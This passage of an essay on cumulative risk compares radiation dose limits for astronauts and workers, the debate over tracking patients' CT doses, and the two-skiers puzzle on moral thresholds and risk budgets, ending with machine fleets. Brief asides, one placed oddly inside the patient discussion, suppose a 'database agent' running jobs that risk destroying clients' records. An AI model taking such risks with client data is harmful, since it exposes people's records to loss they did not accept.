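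NASA replaced this with a single career limit of 600 mSv, or 60 rem, for everyone. NASA set it at the dose at which the average estimate of risk for a 35-year-old woman reaches 3%. The new limit is about three times the old one for her and about one and a half times the old one for a 55-year-old man. Most of the increase comes from using the average estimate instead of the pessimistic one. The National Academies recommended the change in 2021, mostly to provide equal opportunity, but acknowledged that accepting a higher risk seemed to conflict with NASA's duty to protect its crews. A limit of 1% on the average estimate would also have treated everyone alike and would have lowered the permitted dose.

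Under both versions, every dose counts permanently toward an astronaut's limit. By the National Academies' figures, six months on the Moon would give an astronaut about 170 mSv. Three such missions would total about 510 mSv, and a fourth would exceed the limit. An astronaut of the same age with no earlier flights could go instead, although the mission would add about the same risk for either.

A 1,000-day mission to Mars would expose each astronaut to about 1,070 mSv, which is above NASA's limits and above the career limit of 1,000 mSv for European, Canadian and Russian astronauts. The estimated risk of a fatal cancer is 4.2% for a 40-year-old man and 5.1% for a woman of the same age. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for women runs from 1.6% to 16.4%. NASA would need a waiver for the mission and for every member of the crew. In 2021, it was the only space agency known to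 have a process for granting one.

Cucinotta, Schimmerling and colleagues (2021), in *A Proposed Change to Astronaut Exposures Limits Is a Giant Leap Backwards*, argue that a dose limit with waivers amounts to no limit. They point out that later versions of the risk model behind the 600 mSv figure, which Francis Cucinotta developed, suggest the risk at that dose could be well above 3% for a woman of 35. Much of the uncertainty concerns heavy ions in cosmic radiation, which damage cells differently from the gamma rays and X-rays that researchers have mostly studied in people. Under the old limit, that uncertainty lowered the permitted dose, so NASA had a reason to pay for research that might reduce it. A limit calculated from the average estimate weakens that incentive.

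They also doubt that the old limit kept women from flying. Under that limit, a woman who first flew at 35 could spend two years in total on the International Space Station, longer than any astronaut had then spent there. They think the new limit is unfair to older astronauts, whose risk from a given dose is lower. Experienced astronauts would reach the limit and leave, which could make missions more dangerous for the rest of the crew.

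The claim about waivers is overstated for ordinary missions, where the limit can still keep someone off a crew, but it is nearly true for Mars. If everybody needs a waiver, whoever grants the waivers decides who goes. Cucinotta and colleagues assume that this would be NASA, and they consider it unethical for an employer to decide how much harm it may do to its own staff. They would give the decision to an independent body, like the boards that review medical experiments on people. Anthropic and OpenAI were in NASA's position when they decided to restart their models in 2026.

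### Hidden doses

All of these limits depend on accurate records, but they also give people a reason to falsify them. In July 2012 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that an executive of Build-Up, a subcontractor at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had told workers in December 2011 to cover their dosimeters with lead. A dosimeter measures its wearer's radiation dose, and lead blocks part of the radiation, so the covered devices would show a lower dose than the workers received. The executive's reason was that workers who reached the limit of 50 mSv a year would lose their jobs at nuclear plants for the rest of the year. The company admitted that some workers had used the covers.

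The Fukushima case shows that people can get around a limit on the total risk they take by tampering with how that risk is measured, though one subcontractor can't show how common this is. Both the employer and the workers stood to gain from the false measurement, whereas when a driver hides an accident, the insurer has an interest in finding out.

The temptation to hide a dose depends on how long that dose would count toward a limit. Under an annual limit, hiding a rem allows extra work only until the end of the year. Under a five-year limit it can allow extra work for five years, and under a career limit, for the rest of the worker's career. Under the NRC's proposal, a worker who reached 5 rem would therefore have less reason to hide the next one, because an extension could keep her at work legally. But a worker who hoped for an extension later would have a reason to hide doses even in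 years when she was far below the annual limit.

The US deduction for missing records removes the advantage of losing a file, but it doesn't address false numbers in a complete file. An independent measurement would address that problem. NASA's dose figures come partly from dosimeters that astronauts wear and partly from biodosimetry, which estimates dose from damage to a person's cells. Covering a dosimeter with lead would not affect the biodosimetry estimate.

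## Whether a patient's past scans should count against the next one

Hospital patients have no dose limit, and some receive far more radiation than the rules allow a worker. Much of it comes from computed tomography (CT), which combines many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis delivers about 8 mSv. *European multicenter study on recurrent imaging practice in computed tomography* (Brambilla, Vassileva et al., 2026) collected records from 31 facilities in 18 countries. At the average facility, 2.9% of the adults scanned in 2023 received at least 100 mSv from CT over three years. One patient received 1,189 mSv in that time, about twice what NASA allows an astronaut in a career.

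Many hospitals now have software that can add up these doses, so a doctor considering another scan may see the patient's running total. Radiologists and medical physicists disagree about whether the doctor should take it into account.

### Two patients who need the same scan

Jonathan Eisenberg and colleagues argued in 2012 that a patient's past radiation dose should not affect the decision to order another scan. They compared two patients, one of whom had already had twenty CT scans totaling 180 mSv. A doctor who refuses that patient a scan because of the 180 mSv, but would order it for the other, is making a sunk-cost error. As Health Imaging's *Will access to rad dose histories lead to illogical decisions?* explains, nobody can recover a sunk cost, so it shouldn't influence a decision made now. People usually make this error by continuing something, as when they sit through a bad film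 because they paid for the ticket, but here the doctor makes it by refusing a scan.

The argument relies on the same assumption as the NRC's risk estimate, that risk rises in proportion to dose. Under this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, no dose is completely safe. The twenty scans averaged 9 mSv each, and on the NRC's estimate, another 9 mSv adds 0.045 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,200, to either patient's risk. If the next scan has a 1% chance of saving the patient's life, the benefit is about 22 times the added risk for both patients.

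The earlier scans added about 0.9 percentage points to one patient's risk of cancer. After five lucky jobs, it is clear that the database agent has destroyed nothing, but this patient may wait years to learn whether the scans caused a cancer. But refusing the next scan would not reduce the risk from the earlier ones.

The comparison works only if the two patients are otherwise alike, and real patients with high totals often differ from the rest. *Radiation risk issues in recurrent imaging* (Brower and Rehani, 2021) describes a study in which about 90% of patients with 100 mSv or more had a history of cancer. A cancer caused by radiation takes a long time to appear, so another scan adds less risk for someone who is old or very ill. A doctor who treated a high total as a warning might therefore be most reluctant to scan some of the patients whom radiation is least likely to harm.

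### When the total changes the next risk

Suppose H(D) is the total risk from a lifetime dose of D. A further dose of d then adds:

$$H(D+d) - H(D)$$

If risk is proportional to total dose, H(D) = kD, a scan of dose d adds a risk of kd regardless of the patient's past dose. If the risk curve bends upwards, each unit of dose does more harm than the last, so the same scan is more dangerous for a patient with a higher past dose. If the curve levels off, the scan is less dangerous for that patient.

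The table shows how much risk a 9 mSv scan would add if risk rose with dose along a straight line or either of two invented curves. All three start with the NRC's risk per unit of dose. By 180 mSv, the risk from each further unit has doubled on one curve and halved on the other.

| How risk rises with total dose | Added risk with no past dose | Added risk after 180 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.045% | 0.045% |
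| Curve that steepens | 0.046% | 0.091% |
| Curve that levels off | 0.044% | 0.022% |

A doctor who isn't sure which model is right can average their risk estimates, weighted by confidence in each. With 80% confidence in the straight line and 10% in each of the two curves, the scan adds about 0.047% to the patient's risk after an earlier 180 mSv, and 0.045% without that earlier dose. A difference this small could change the decision only if the scan was barely worth doing.

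Radiation burns to the skin do follow a steepening curve. They are a risk mainly in long interventional procedures, in which doctors use continuous X-ray images to guide instruments through the body. According to *Proper Use of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients Undergoing Medical Imaging*, a set of answers from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), the first exposure damages the outer layers of skin, and if another follows before they heal, the tissue underneath has less protection. AAPM therefore thinks it reasonable for doctors to consider the dose from the previous two or three months. Such injuries are rare, occurring in between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 100,000 procedures according to Brower and Rehani, and most are in patients who have had repeated procedures on the same area.

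This case is like the missing backup, because the earlier dose has changed the present state of the skin. A doctor who could measure the hidden damage directly would not need the dose record. Unlike a lifetime total, which never falls, the record also matters less as the skin heals.

AAPM knows of no similar mechanism for cancer, but some specialists think timing matters. According to *Dosimetric quantities and effective dose in medical imaging* (2021), ten CT scans in a few days carry a different risk from ten scans over ten years. Jenia Vassileva, then a radiation protection specialist at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in a 2020 IAEA news report that risks may rise with a series of procedures, especially within a short time. A series carries more risk than a single scan, but if short gaps also make each scan more dangerous, the straight line is wrong. Doctors would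 then have a reason to look at recent doses, though not to count a scan from ten years ago.

Children are generally more sensitive to radiation, so their risk rises more steeply with dose, and a doctor should want a better reason for each scan. But if the risk still rises in a straight line, a child's tenth scan adds as much risk as the first would at the same age.

### What radiologists do with a dose history

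Pandharipande, Eisenberg and colleagues, in *How radiation exposure histories influence physician imaging decisions* (2013), tested how radiologists reason about this. They asked radiologists at three academic medical centres to recommend imaging for an imaginary patient who had already had several CT scans. They also asked whether the radiologists accepted the linear no-threshold model, and whether they understood what it implied for this patient. Of 578 radiologists, 322 responded:

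| Answer | Radiologists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the risks of past scans into account | 295 of 322 | 92% |
| Accepted the linear no-threshold model | 196 of 322 | 61% |
| Rejected the model | 79 of 322 | 25% |
| Could not judge the model | 47 of 322 | 15% |
| Decided consistently with their view of the model | 98 of 275 | 36% |
| Understood what the model implied | 13 of 322 | 4% |

The top two rows are so large that at least 169 of the 196 radiologists who accepted the model must also have counted past risks, which they should ignore under the model. Residents, fellows and senior doctors did about equally badly, so experience doesn't seem to correct the mistake.

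Respondents to the survey answered questions about an imaginary patient, and 44% of those invited didn't take part. The survey also may not show how often real patients miss a scan. Brower and Rehani point out that in most countries referring doctors have more influence than radiologists over who gets a CT scan, and that referring doctors often don't know the risks of high cumulative doses. They add that thousands of hospital systems in Europe and the United States have kept records of cumulative doses for years, with no evidence that these records have prevented necessary scans. That is reassuring only if researchers have looked for such cases, and a scan that a doctor never orders is hard to find in the records.

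### Position statements since 2021

The dispute became official in May 2021, when the IAEA and eight other organisations, including the European Society of Radiology, issued the *Joint Position Statement and Call for Action for Strengthening Radiation Protection* in collaboration with the World Health Organization. They ask doctors who can foresee a series of scans to justify the whole series, weighing its total benefits and risks. They also want information about earlier scans, including the dose, to be available for this decision where possible, and hospital systems to track each patient's exposure over time.

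AAPM, the American College of Radiology and the Health Physics Society, all American societies, replied in August. They hold that doctors should decide about the next scan on clinical grounds, including the results of earlier scans, and not on the dose from those scans (AAPM, 2021). They make an exception for effects such as skin damage, and they do not object to using dose records for research. Their statement is due to lapse on 31 December 2026 unless AAPM renews it.

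The UK Health Security Agency and the British Institute of Radiology agreed with the Americans in a joint statement in July 2023 (BIR, 2023). They also make an exception for skin injuries and similar effects. They say doctors should consider past dose when they plan several high-dose procedures on the same area within a short time and expect such effects.

Earlier that year, the IAEA had called a meeting of experts to reconcile the two positions. *Recurrent medical imaging exposures for the care of patients* (Frush, Vassileva and colleagues, 2024) presents the meeting's recommendations, which also stress the patient's part in the decision. Specialists set out opposing views again in *Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* (Frush, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), and *Low-energy ionizing radiation and carcinogenesis* (2026) still advises doctors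 to consider accumulated dose before they prescribe a scan.

The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. Neither proposes a cap on a patient's total dose, and the IAEA, in its statement, warns doctors and patients against declining a justified scan solely because of radiation. The two sides could also agree on how to plan a series of scans. Suppose a patient needs ten follow-up examinations, by CT at 9 mSv each or by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which doesn't use this kind of radiation. The CT series would add 0.45 percentage points to the patient's risk, and the doctor should weigh all of it before choosing. After five CT scans, the doctor should weigh only the half of that risk that the remaining scans would add. Haviv's problem doesn't arise here because the scans don't share a cap. If each CT scan was worth its risk at the start, each remaining one still is, unless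 the patient's condition or the available tests have changed.

Whether a doctor should see the running total at all is still disputed. Ioannis Sechopoulos, who chaired the group that first wrote AAPM's answers, opposes linking it to the patient's medical record. He expects doctors to choose a less suitable test to avoid radiation, insurers to use the figures as an excuse to pay only for cheaper ultrasound, and worried patients to refuse scans they need.

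He also objects to the totals because they are sums of effective dose, a quantity that averages the harm over people of all ages and both sexes. A man of 75 and a woman of 20 can have the same total but very different risks. According to AAPM, there is no common standard for calculating effective dose from what the machines report. Supporters of tracking accept much of this criticism, and in its statement, the IAEA calls for better and more standardized estimates.

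Vassileva defends tracking in the 2025 panel. She agrees that the decision to scan should rest mainly on that scan's benefits and risks, but thinks the patient's history would add to the assessment. If the linear model is right, it is hard to see what the patient's past dose could add to an assessment of the next scan's cancer risk. Her argument from research is stronger. Records that link doses to patients' later health could show whether the linear model is right at low doses, and the argument about sunk costs depends on that model.

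### A high total as a sign of unnecessary scans

A high total may also be evidence that somebody is ordering too many scans. Brower and Rehani describe a study of 356 emergency patients with suspected kidney stones, 79% of whom had at least two abdominal CT scans and 15% at least four. Repeat scans for this condition rarely change the treatment. In a trial at several hospitals, ultrasound worked about as well as CT for the first diagnosis, and patients who had it first received less radiation overall.

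Pandharipande and colleagues accept using a patient's history to judge how useful another scan would be. In the example that AuntMinnie reports, a patient with unexplained abdominal pain has had five CT scans in a month, and none has found anything. A doctor should ask whether a sixth would help, because the first five have made it less likely to find anything, though no more dangerous.

David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford, replies in the 2025 panel that the doctor needs to know about the scans, not the dose. A total of 45 mSv could come from five scans for the same pain or for five separate injuries. A doctor can tell which from a list of dates, body parts and findings, but not from the total dose. AAPM gives the example of a patient who has a head scan at one hospital and goes to another on the same day. If doctors there can see the first scan, they may not need to repeat it.

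Larson is right when the list is available. A total could still be a useful alarm for a doctor who has twenty old reports and no time to read them, provided that it leads the doctor to the reports and isn't used to decide on the next scan. Aaron Sodickson's work shows how the emphasis has moved away from the total dose. In 2009 he and his colleagues studied 130 emergency patients who had made at least three visits with CT scans within a year, and found that half had received ten or more scans in eight years. DAIC's *Physicians Should Review Patient's CT Imaging History* (2009) reports their advice that doctors should review both the scans and the cumulative dose before ordering another scan. In 2021 Sodickson helped prepare AAPM's answers, which recommend considering the past scans but not the dose.

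Cumulative doses are more informative about hospitals than about individual patients. Brambilla and colleagues found that the share of patients who reached 100 mSv over three years ranged from zero at one facility to 8.6% at another. They propose a benchmark based on the yearly dose that three-quarters of a facility's patients stay below. If that dose is above about 17.6 mSv, the facility should review its practice. Some facilities will exceed the benchmark because they treat sicker people, so a high figure is only a reason to investigate. But the review can reduce unnecessary radiation without denying anyone a scan because of their past dose.

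### Why workers have a limit and patients do not

The sunk-cost argument seems to apply to radiation workers too, since the next rem is no more dangerous to a worker who has already reached the annual limit. AAPM accepts this but still supports limits for workers, mainly because workers, unlike patients, get no medical benefit from their exposure. Like the NRC, it sees the limits as a way to keep radiation work about as safe as other jobs.

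Workers exposed to radiation earn wages and may value the job highly, so Sechopoulos goes too far in writing that they draw no benefit from the exposure. The more important difference is that an employer gains from the work while the worker takes the dose, whereas a patient receives both the benefit and the risk of a scan. The doctor and the patient can therefore weigh one against the other. Vassileva and Holmberg (2021), in *Radiation protection perspective to recurrent medical imaging*, explain that patients have no dose limit so that they don't lose the benefits of scans.

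A limit also has different effects in the two settings. When a worker reaches it, the employer can add shielding, postpone the job or send a colleague. Sending a colleague only moves the risk, but it keeps one person from bearing most of it. Whether the risk is shared fairly depends on past doses, not only on the danger of the next rem, so counting past dose for that purpose is not a sunk-cost error.

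Nobody else can have a scan on a patient's behalf. Suppose a hospital capped each patient's total dose at 100 mSv, and a patient with 95 mSv from cancer treatment needed a 9 mSv scan after a car crash to check for internal bleeding. The cap would block the scan, sparing her a risk of about 1 in 2,200 but leaving her doctors to guess whether she was bleeding, and it would not make any other patient safer.

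The case against a cap is weaker when people other than the patient gain from the scan. A doctor may order one to save time or avoid blame, and a hospital may earn money from it. The patient's position is then more like the worker's. Even so, a cap on her total would be a poor remedy, since it would allow every needless scan until she reached it and then block the next one even if she needed it. Brower and Rehani suggest treating high-dose imaging somewhat like controlled drugs, with a framework for the doctors who prescribe it and the facilities that carry it out, which would put the restriction on the people who make the decision.

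Patients can't take much part in the decision if nobody tells them about the radiation. Armin Ansari argues in the 2025 panel that the dose is a relevant part of a patient's health record and that patients should receive it. Brunger and Kendall (2024), in *Review of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients*, examine the ethics of a "do not disclose" standard for cumulative doses. It is reasonable to worry that patients will misunderstand the dose, given how radiologists did in the survey, but that is a better reason to explain it than to withhold it.

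Ansari would also give patients a benchmark, like the normal range printed beside a blood test result. A benchmark for a single scan could show that the machine had used more radiation than usual. But a normal range for a lifetime total would be misleading, because patients and doctors would probably read its upper end as a limit.

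## Small permitted risks that add up: the two skiers

A doctor can order a scan because its benefit outweighs a small risk of cancer. Some moral rules forbid that kind of weighing. Absolutists, for example, hold that killing an innocent person is wrong however many others it would save. That rule is clear enough when the facts are known, but people sometimes have to act without knowing who is innocent.

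Jackson and Smith (2006) turned this difficulty into a puzzle in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and Tarsney (2018) retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot him dead. A marksman accepts a moral theory that requires her to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids her to kill people who are a danger through no fault of their own. She can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

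Suppose the theory lets her shoot only if she is at least 95% sure that she won't kill an innocent person. She is 96% sure that each skier is a murderer, and the two probabilities are independent. Each shot passes the test, but the chance that both skiers are murderers is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so the pair of shots fails. The theory seems to require each shot but forbid her to take both.

Absolutists need some threshold like this. If they demanded certainty, nobody could ever act, and if any doubt excused a killing, the ban would never apply. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, thinks such theories risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Counting a wrongful killing as infinitely bad doesn't help, because any positive chance of an infinite loss is itself an infinite expected loss. In an example from Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical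 Priority*, a doctor has three drugs that will each cure a fatal disease, with a 20%, 1% and one in 100 million chance of a fatal reaction. All three drugs get the same score.

### The second shot

Suppose the marksman has shot the first skier and is aiming at the second. What she may do now depends on how the theory counts the first shot, and in one version on how that shot turned out:

| What she has learned about the first skier | Second shot judged alone | Budget of 5% on risk taken | 95% test on both shots, using what she now knows |
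|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden (92%) |
| He was a murderer | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed (96%) |
| He was innocent | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden (0%) |

The budget on risk taken has 1% left whatever she learns, and another shot would use 4%. The results in the last column depend on luck. A marksman who learns the truth after every shot is allowed to keep shooting until she kills an innocent person, and after seventeen skiers the chance that she has done so is about 50%. From then on she is never allowed to shoot again, because nothing she does later can raise the chance of a clean record above zero. She would have to let ten people die rather than take a 4% risk that she was allowed to take the day before.

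These figures assume that learning whether the first skier is guilty would not change the probability that the second is. If any attack would be one they planned together, so that both are guilty or neither is, the chance that both shots are justified is 96% from the start, and there is no conflict.

### From one small risk to ten certain deaths

Any answer to the puzzle has to say what happens when somebody splits one act into several or combines several into one. Tarsney tests this with a chain of cases, each only slightly different from the one before:

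1. Somebody runs a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people.
2. A thousand people each do this once, independently of one another.
3. One person does it a thousand times during her life.
4. She does it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. She presses a master button that has the same effect as all the others.
6. The master button is the only one, so she must take all the risks or none.
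7. The risks are linked, so that exactly ten innocent people will die, though she doesn't know which.
8. She knows their names.

In the third case, the chance that nobody innocent dies is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, and the average number of innocent deaths is ten. Anyone who accepts every step must allow the certain killing of ten innocent people to save 10,000, which is what absolutists wanted to rule out. Absolutists therefore have to reject at least one step, and the replies to the skiers case differ over which one.

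Tarsney would judge each choice separately. He argues that absolutists already think this way, since they forbid a lie even if telling it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. If they don't let a person trade one choice against another, they have no reason to add up the risks of separate choices. On this view, the marksman may shoot both skiers.

This answer depends on how we count choices. If she could kill both skiers with a single bullet, or either one alone, Tarsney would still count two choices, because she controls separately whether each skier dies. If she could only shoot both with one bullet or shoot neither, shooting would be one choice with a 92% chance of being right, and she would not be allowed to shoot. So she may kill both skiers with one bullet only if she could also have killed them separately, even though the people at risk and the probabilities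 are the same. Tarsney accepts this as a drawback of his view. In his chain, he stops at the point where there are no longer separate buttons.

Tarsney also tries to explain where a threshold could come from. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint a house this afternoon but would rather go to a football game. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and breaking one ranks below any. If p is the probability that they promised, helping has probability p of a better outcome than enjoying the game, and going has probability 1 − p of a good afternoon without a broken promise. Once p reaches 50%, helping is at least as likely as going to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, so going would be irrational. This argument avoids choosing a threshold arbitrarily, but Tarsney acknowledges that 50% is far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent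 person. He treats it as a minimum that other principles could raise.

### Who could object?

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend thresholds by asking whom the ban on killing protects. If the ban rests on what each person is entitled to object to, each skier can object only to the risk of his own wrongful death, which is 4% and so below the threshold. Nobody faces the combined risk of 8%, so nobody can object to it.

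This handles the bullets better than Tarsney's answer does. Each skier's objection is the same whether the marksman uses one bullet or two, and whether or not she could have spared the other man. Splitting an act doesn't get around the rule either, as long as the same person bears all the risks. If a factory exposes one neighbour to a 4% risk of death on ten occasions, the neighbour's total risk is about 34%, and he can object to the whole series. If it exposes ten neighbours once each, none of them can object to the series. The database agent could do all fifty of its jobs if each put a different client's records at risk.

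Dose limits for radiation workers have the same structure, since they cap each person's total and let the employer send a colleague instead. But a rule that limits only each individual's risk places no limit on how many people someone may put at risk. In Tarsney's chain, it allows every step but the last, including the case in which exactly ten innocent people will certainly die, because each of the thousand targets still faces a risk of only 1%. Under this rule, the killing becomes wrong only when the killer learns the victims' names, and Tarsney finds it extremely implausible that the killer could make it permissible by avoiding that information.

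### One test for the whole plan

The marksman could instead apply the 95% test to everything she intends to do. She may then shoot one skier but not both, however many bullets she uses. If each risk is 1%, she may take only five, since 0.99^5 is about 95.1% and a sixth would bring the figure below 95%, so she saves fifty people and lets the other 9,950 die.

It is hard to decide what the plan includes. If it covers one day, the marksman can take five more risks tomorrow. If it covers her whole life, a marksman who shot somebody twenty years ago must stand aside, while a colleague with no such history may fire at the same skier on the same evidence. Tarsney objects that a person shouldn't lose permission because she has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget". This objection is strong when only she can save the ten people, and weaker when a colleague with a rifle is standing beside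 her. But with a colleague there, splitting the work gets around the rule, since two marksmen may each kill one skier although one marksman may not kill both.

### Giving up the threshold

Jackson and Smith, and Huemer too, conclude from problems like these that absolutism fails. The obvious alternative is to weigh the possible wrong against the good. Suppose the wrongful killing of one innocent person counts as much as the loss of w lives, and a murderer's death counts for nothing. Shooting one skier is then worth it if

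$$0.04\,w < 10, \quad \text{that is, if } w < 250$$

For both skiers the condition is 0.08w < 20, which is equivalent to the condition for one skier. Expected harms and benefits add up, so it doesn't matter how an act is divided, and the first shot doesn't affect whether the second is permitted. But if w is 200, the marksman may also kill a person she knows to be innocent to save 201 others. Tarsney thinks this approach gives up most of what was distinctive about moral rules of this kind.

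Others keep the strict priority but let people ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach (2020), in *Moral priorities under risk*, pioneered this approach, and Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the general strategy "discounting". Discounting has its own problem when a risk is split into parts. Suppose a drug can kill a patient in ten different ways, each with a chance of 0.9%. A doctor who ignores risks below 1% would ignore each of them, even though together they amount to a 9% chance of death. Martin Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. That doesn't obviously help the marksman, because nothing abnormal has to happen for one skier in twenty-five to be innocent.

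### Risks already borne

Economists had argued about the second shot in a more general form. Hammond maintains that a decision should depend only on what can still happen. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, starts from decision trees, diagrams in which a person's choices alternate with chance events. He requires a theory to cover every possible finite tree and to give the same advice at any point, whether that point begins a new problem or comes late in an old one. He also requires that only the available consequences matter, whatever the shape of the tree. From this he derives the independence condition. If p, q and r are lotteries over outcomes, and α is a probability above zero, then

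$$p \succeq q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \alpha p + (1-\alpha)\,r \;\succeq\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha)\,r$$

where ⪰ means "is at least as good as". Adding the same chance of r to both options can't change which is better. With a further assumption that small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in behaviour, anyone who meets these requirements must maximise the average of some measure of value. Haviv's limit on bad states violates independence, because the richer chain is the better choice until the poor prospects of chain 1 enter the calculation.

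Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that people who care about the overall pattern of risk have no reason to ignore the part they have already been through. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote his view that a risk someone ran without harm is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant.

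A coin toss shows why this is attractive. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a version in which someone has one indivisible gift for two equally deserving people, Robbie and Bobbie, and prefers tossing a coin to choosing between them. The coin favours Bobbie. If only the future counts, giving Bobbie the gift looks just as unfair as it did before the toss, so the giver should toss again, and keep tossing. The natural way to stop is to tell Robbie that he has had his chance. Machina's own example concerns a mother in a similar position, and Verbeek argues in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* that her preferences depend either on something irrelevant to her own values or on the past.

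However, people don't reliably treat the toss as final. In a laboratory experiment, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018, *When Fair Isn't Fair*) found that the most common pattern was to choose the fair lottery beforehand, then switch to the option with the fairer outcome once the result was known.

Hammond's answer to the coin toss is that a theory can treat "Bobbie gets the gift after a fair toss" and "Bobbie gets the gift without a toss" as different consequences, so that choices don't have to refer separately to the past. He admits that defining "consequence" this broadly can make his principle a tautology, and he would rather argue about which facts should count as part of a consequence. Engineers do much the same when they add a remaining budget to an agent's state.

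The argument then depends on why the earlier risk should count. Robbie's lost chance matters because it was his, and so he received something before he lost. The second skier received nothing from the risk that the marksman imposed on the first, so fairness to the second skier gives the marksman no reason to treat him differently because of that risk. A promise to keep the total risk below 5% would give her such a reason.

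Suppose she has made that promise but checks only the risks still ahead of her, and shoots whenever the check allows it. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of dealing with a conflict between plans and later choices. A myopic person does whatever looks best at each moment, a sophisticated one takes her own future choices into account, and a resolute one sticks to her original plan:

| Marksman | First skier | Second skier | People saved | Chance of killing an innocent person |
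|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Shoots | Shoots | 20 | 7.8% |
| Sophisticated | Lets him pass | Shoots | 10 | 4% |
| Resolute | Shoots | Lets him pass | 10 | 4% |

The sophisticated marksman doesn't shoot the first skier because she knows that she would also shoot the second. The resolute marksman keeps the promise without needing to distrust herself, but at the second skier she turns down a shot that would pass her check.

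Gul and Lantto offer a compromise that supports the resolute marksman. They let past risks affect later choices only to the extent that those risks have changed the available options. If a person's best original plan is still open and no new options have appeared, it must be acceptable to continue with it. The marksman's plan to stop after one shot meets this condition as long as she learns nothing about the first skier. If she learns that he was a murderer, her prospects have improved, and the condition no longer guarantees that stopping is acceptable.

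### One machine or the whole fleet

Suppose instead that two rescue drones from the same manufacturer replace the marksman, each with a different owner and a different skier to watch. If each drone acts for its owner, each shot passes the 95% test, but if both act for the manufacturer, the two shots together fail it. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom a machine acts for. The machine might act for its user, who would otherwise have made the choice, or for a designer or regulator who settles thousands of such choices at once.

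Thoma shows that the answer can change what the machine should do. Suppose a rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves more lives on average, 1.5 against 1. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a designer has to choose in advance, and the same choice will apply to a hundred such cases. The certain option saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so refusing it looks unreasonable.

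Her other example is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. Changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

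Thoma thinks a machine that acts for its user should allow for that person's caution, perhaps through an adjustable setting, while one that acts for a designer should go by the averages. Cautious machines will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. But following the averages would impose choices that many users would reject, in matters that people used to decide for themselves. It also seems unfair to blame a user for a decision that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Thoma therefore doubts the common view that users and designers can simply share responsibility.

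Her figures assume that the cases are independent, but they may not be if the machines run the same software. Suppose all one hundred gambles depend on the same untested piece of equipment, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere. The average is still 150 lives, but there is a 50% chance of saving nobody, so the designer has as much reason for caution as a single rescuer. Shared software also matters for Tarsney's chain, because unlike a thousand people who each decide to take a small risk, a thousand copies of one program may carry out a single decision by its designer.

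A designer can't simply apply the marksman's 95% test to the fleet. The chance of a fleet without any deaths would fall below 95% at the 18th such situation if every car stayed in its lane, and at the 52nd if every car changed lanes. From then on, neither option would pass, but the cars would still have to do one or the other. Comparing average deaths always gives an answer. Thoma's designer reaches that rule by considering all the choices together, but each car can apply it to one situation at a time, without a count of the risks the fleet has already taken. An earlier crash matters only if it shows that the estimates were wrong.
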